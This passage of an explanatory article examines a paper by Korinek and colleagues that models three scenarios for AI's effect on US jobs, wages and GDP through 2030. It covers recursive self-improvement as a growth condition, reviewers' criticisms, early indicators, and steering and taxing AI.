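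This depends heavily on how the economists asked about AI's abilities. They gave people eight tasks, from writing routine emails to making a Nobel-level discovery, and the median respondent expected AI to manage six of them by 2030, which translates into 71 percent of cognitive work. But when the economists asked cognitive workers about their own hours, the median answer was 27 percent, which suggests that people find it easier to imagine AI doing other people's jobs than their own. Using the 27 percent figure would put *m* at 0.27 × 0.62, or about 17 percent, below even the modest scenario.

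### If AI improves itself

Anthropic says the extreme scenario would likely require recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps develop better AI, which then speeds up development further. Amodei wrote in June that AI already produces most of the code at major AI companies, but that is only part of the process, since people still choose most of the research directions.

Economists take the idea seriously because of a result about growth. In the paper, new ideas arrive according to

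growth rate of ideas = constant × R ÷ A^2.86,

where *A* is the stock of ideas and *R* is research effort. The exponent reflects evidence that ideas get harder to find. Once the stock has doubled, it takes about seven times as much research to keep it growing at the same rate.

Suppose AI does the research and improves with each discovery, so that *R* grows in proportion to A^p. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(p − 2.86), so progress slows down despite the automation if *p* is below 2.86 and speeds up with each discovery if *p* is above it. If *p* is 3.86, for example, the first doubling of ideas might take six months, the second three months and the third six weeks. Infinitely many doublings would fit into one year, which is the "singularity" that McCrory mentioned in July.

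Nothing physical can grow without limit, so the result is best read as a condition for growth to keep accelerating until something else stops it, such as weak links or experiments that take a fixed amount of time.

Korinek and colleagues' model cannot produce a singularity because they assume that research spending is a fixed share of GDP, so AI increases research only as much as it increases the economy. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent larger in 2030 than it would have been without AI. This follows fairly directly from the assumption, though they call it surprising, and they accept that the true effect is likely to be larger. Self-improvement enters the scenarios only through the values they choose for AI's progress. The model can therefore be used to estimate what a rapid improvement in AI might do to jobs, but not whether AI research would produce one.

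### Omissions and criticism

The model's most important omission is probably demand. Laid-off people spend less, which can cost shop assistants and builders their jobs too. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*, points out that the model calculates GDP from what the economy can produce, without accounting for whether anyone can buy it. In the extreme scenario, unemployment outside cognitive work falls. A recession or a financial crisis could reverse that and push total unemployment well above 11.9 percent.

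Accounting for other omissions would lower the figure. The model assumes that everyone who loses a job keeps looking for another, whereas in past upheavals many people left the labor force and stopped counting as unemployed. It also assumes that governments do nothing in response. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* adds that political opposition to data centers or demands for a pause could slow AI down. The omissions don't cancel out in any predictable way, so 11.9 percent shouldn't be read as precise to a tenth of a point.

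In the extreme scenario, the United States would have 56 percent more capital by early 2030 than it would without AI, which is hard to believe. The model starts with about $3.50 of capital for every dollar of annual output, so companies would have to build nearly two years' worth of GDP in three and a half years. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary saving would not supply capital this readily, but argue that investors around the world can finance data centers quickly. When they assume that the supply of capital is much less responsive, the gain in GDP shrinks from 32 to 21 percent, and the average wage is 9 percent lower than without AI instead of 10 percent higher.

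Some economists who read a draft questioned whether exposed occupations will shrink at all. The model more or less guarantees that they will, because it assumes an elasticity of 0.5 between tasks. At that value, when AI makes a task cheaper, demand for it doesn't grow enough to keep the same number of people employed. The Jevons effect, in which demand grows enough to raise employment, would require an elasticity above 1. Published estimates range from below 1 to above it.

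The reviewers disagreed about the scenarios. Some thought the extreme one was better described as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated effects already visible. More than one argued that the paper underestimates how much AI could speed up technological progress.

Ben Moll, who was among those reviewers, and Alex Imas have separately dismissed predictions of double-digit growth in the next decade. As Nolan summarizes his view, Moll thinks an explosion in growth would require AI to spread far faster than earlier technologies and to improve itself through automated research. People would also have to buy enough of what AI makes cheap to absorb all the extra output, and the economy would have to avoid a major cyber incident that destroyed trust. He suspects that people in the industry extrapolate from their own corner of the economy. GDP in the extreme scenario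 grows by 40 percent between mid-2026 and early 2030, or about 10 percent a year, so his objection applies to that scenario but not to the substantial one.

### Early signs

Korinek told Axios that the next year or two will show how quickly AI's abilities improve, how fast the technology spreads and how much it raises productivity. The paper adds a fourth indicator, how long displaced workers take to find new jobs. Most of these indicators track causes of disruption rather than its effects, which is sensible because the effects come late, and almost all of the divergence between the scenarios happens after 2027.

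The growth curves in the paper imply the following shares of all work done by or with AI:

| | Mid-2026 | Mid-2027 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2029 | Early 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 1.4% | 1.9% | 2.6% | 3.5% | 4% |
| Substantial | 1.4% | 2.8% | 5.3% | 9.3% | 12% |
| Extreme | 1.4% | 4.5% | 11.6% | 23.3% | 30% |

McCrory's forecast of no noticeable effect on unemployment runs to July 2027. It could well come true even on the extreme path, so its success would be weak evidence about 2030.

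The early signs are also harder to interpret than Korinek's remark suggests. By mid-2027, people would use AI for 12 percent of suitable work in the modest scenario and 19 percent in the extreme one. No survey measures that share. The Census Bureau counts firms that use AI at all, so Korinek and colleagues had to guess how much lower the share of work was. Slower job finding in exposed occupations, which Kaymak has already reported, would fit the more disruptive scenarios, but a weak hiring market can also cause it.

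AI's abilities and adoption may also advance at different speeds. Nolan reports that Jack Clark, who leads the institute that published the paper, told NPR he expects very fast technical progress but slower adoption than most people assume. If AI had the reach of the extreme scenario and the adoption rate of the modest one, it would do 10 percent of all work (0.5 × 0.2), slightly less than in the substantial scenario. Impressive new models alone therefore don't show that the extreme scenario has begun.

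McCrory's comparison of exposed and unexposed jobs would be useful again later in the decade. In the substantial scenario, unemployment rises by 1.6 percentage points among cognitive workers and falls in other occupations. That difference should be detectable, even though the national rate would rise by only 0.8 points.

### Steering AI and taxing it

McCrory told Axios that "we have agency over which future is likely to materialize". At Harvard later that month, he said his team was exploring whether Anthropic could steer its technology toward augmenting workers instead of replacing them. Economists call this directed technical change. "I don't actually know if it's possible or not," he said, according to The Harvard Crimson.

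In the paper's approximate formulas, the productivity gain doesn't depend on how much of AI's work is automated. If Anthropic and its competitors could cut the automated share in the substantial scenario from 75 to 25 percent, the average wage would rise by nearly 4 percent instead of about 2, and workers would keep between 58 and 59 percent of national income instead of about 56. But GDP would rise by roughly 6 percent instead of 9, because companies would build less capital. One company can't make this change alone if its customers can buy automation elsewhere, and Anthropic earns money whether or not the work is automated. McCrory said he wanted to help the company understand such trade-offs between public benefit and commercial interest.

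He also expects AI to widen inequality among workers, because the people adopting it tend to be better paid. Wallstreetcn reports him saying that in Anthropic's tests, stronger AI models systematically got better deals when negotiating against weaker ones, and the people they represented didn't notice. If AI agents come to handle a lot of buying and selling, those who can afford the best model could gain at everyone else's expense.

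McCrory discussed a token tax at the same event. Tokens are the small pieces of text that language models process. INET Oxford's *Token taxes as a mechanism for reducing AI-driven power concentration* defines token taxes as surcharges on running a model, applied at the point of sale. McCrory compared the idea to a carbon or tobacco tax. A company that automates a job saves the wage but doesn't pay for the unemployment that follows, so it may automate more than is good for society. He also said that governments rely heavily on taxing labor and may need to tax consumption more if workers' share of income falls. Wallstreetcn reports that he said all this needs more research.

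Amodei had a different purpose when he suggested a levy of about 3 percent on AI revenue, which would mainly raise money. A tax that small would hardly discourage anyone from automating. The average price businesses paid per million tokens fell 41 percent between March and September 2026, according to Ramp data that Nolan cites, so the decline would have offset a 3 percent surcharge within weeks. A much higher rate might slow automation, but it would also make AI more expensive for the nurse or engineer who uses it as an aid. Unless the tax distinguished between the two uses, it would work against McCrory's other aim of steering AI toward helping workers.
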